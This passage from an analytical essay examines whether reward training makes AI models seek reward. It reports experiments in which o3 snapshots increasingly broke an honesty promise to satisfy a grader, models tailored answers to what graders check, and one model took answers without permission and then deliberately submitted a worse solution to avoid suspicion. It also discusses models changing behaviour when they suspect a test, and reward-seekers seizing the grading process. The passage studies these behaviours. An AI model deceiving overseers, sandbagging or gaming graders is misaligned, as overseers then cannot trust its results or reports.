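where $\operatorname{logit} R$ is the logarithm of $R/(1-R)$. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. As a check, the researchers trained models to please a known party, which could be the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method picked out the right one each time.

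They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capability-focused training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when told the grader rewards task completion | Broke its promise when told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
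| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader cared about completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early snapshot and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training, while the balance between other parties changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferences by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 points after training that rewarded cheating on tests.

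The two copies had the same history of rewards and differed only in the documents they had read, so a fixed habit of completing tasks, or of being honest, can't explain these results. By the end of its training, o3's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader would reward. This is the best evidence so far that training with reward can make something like the second premise true.

It still doesn't meet Turner's definition. In the promise test, the model that believed the grader rewarded completion could expect approval for completing the task, so it never had to choose between the two. In the coding tests, the grader and the users had conflicting preferences on matters such as quotation marks, where following the grader doesn't harm the task. Some transcripts come closer. In one that the researchers selected, the user asked for an odd number, a note revealed that the grader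 rewarded even ones, and the model ignored the user. A single selected example doesn't show that it would do so reliably.

Højmark and colleagues also measured how models respond to the grader's approval, not whether they try to take over the grading. They predict that an extreme reward-seeker might try to seize the reward process. They acknowledge that they can't distinguish a model that values approval in itself from one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding modification.

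### What developers have found in their own models

The same study reviews findings from several laboratories that suggest o3 is not unusual. Early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would probably check and tailored their answers to it. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs that the model was thinking about a grader when neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned one.

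Anthropic's work on Claude Fable 5 went further by intervening on the network. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation was helping to produce the high scores. The model also represented tasks differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and this difference grew during training. Turner's picture of a network with no thoughts about its reward no longer fits models like this one, although a system can use a fact about its grader without valuing the grader's approval for its own sake.

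Another Anthropic model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. An agent pursuing only its next score wouldn't do that. The behaviour fits better with a model that also considers what happens after the score, whether to get later rewards or to avoid being caught for some other reason.

A model's written reasoning has to be read with care. For *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers had users tell a model that they were its graders, then separately recorded whether its reasoning mentioned the grader, gave the grader as a reason to answer, and suspected a test. A model that mentions its grader may only be noting a fact about its situation. Suspicion of a test creates a different problem, because the model may be adjusting its behaviour to what it thinks an evaluator is looking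 for. Christiano believes systems already do this, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a model sided with users because it thought the graders would reward that. Taken at face value, its choice would have counted as evidence against reward-seeking.

### Telling a want from a habit

We can't tell from a system's behaviour in familiar situations whether it wants reward, because a habit, a wish to do the task and a wish for reward all lead to the same behaviour there. Their effects differ when something changes and the system isn't trained further.

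| What changes | Learned habit | Wants the task done | Wants reward as a means | Wants reward for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system learns that the grader now rewards something other than the task | Carries on as before | Does the task | Follows the grader | Follows the grader |
| It finds a new way to raise its reward without doing the task | Ignores it | Ignores it | Uses it | Uses it |
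| The same, but it knows that nobody will see or use the reward | Ignores it | Ignores it | Ignores it | Uses it |

The experiments on o3 belong in the first row. The second row is close to Turner's own test. A convincing version of that test would use a method of tampering that the system had never seen rewarded, and would cover many kinds of task. Repeating it on a model that had never read about AI systems seeking reward would also help, because a model that had might be imitating what it read.

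The line between the first column and the others isn't perfectly sharp. "Find out what the grader checks and do that" could itself be a habit that earned reward in thousands of training tasks. If it extends to new graders, new tasks and new methods, it produces the same behavior in those cases as a desire for reward would, and calling it a habit does little to help predict what the system will do. The claim about superintelligence depends on how far this tendency extends, and in particular on whether a system that has only ever satisfied graders would also take control of the grading.

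The bottom row matters because the two kinds of reward-seeker would behave differently after a takeover. A system that sought approval only to avoid modification would no longer need its reward signal once nobody could modify the system, while one that valued the signal itself would keep defending it, as Cohen's agent does. To run this test, researchers would have to convince a model that a reward had no further consequences, which is difficult if the model suspects that it is being tested. They might do this by training the model on documents that describe such a reward, as Højmark and colleagues did for the grader's preferences.
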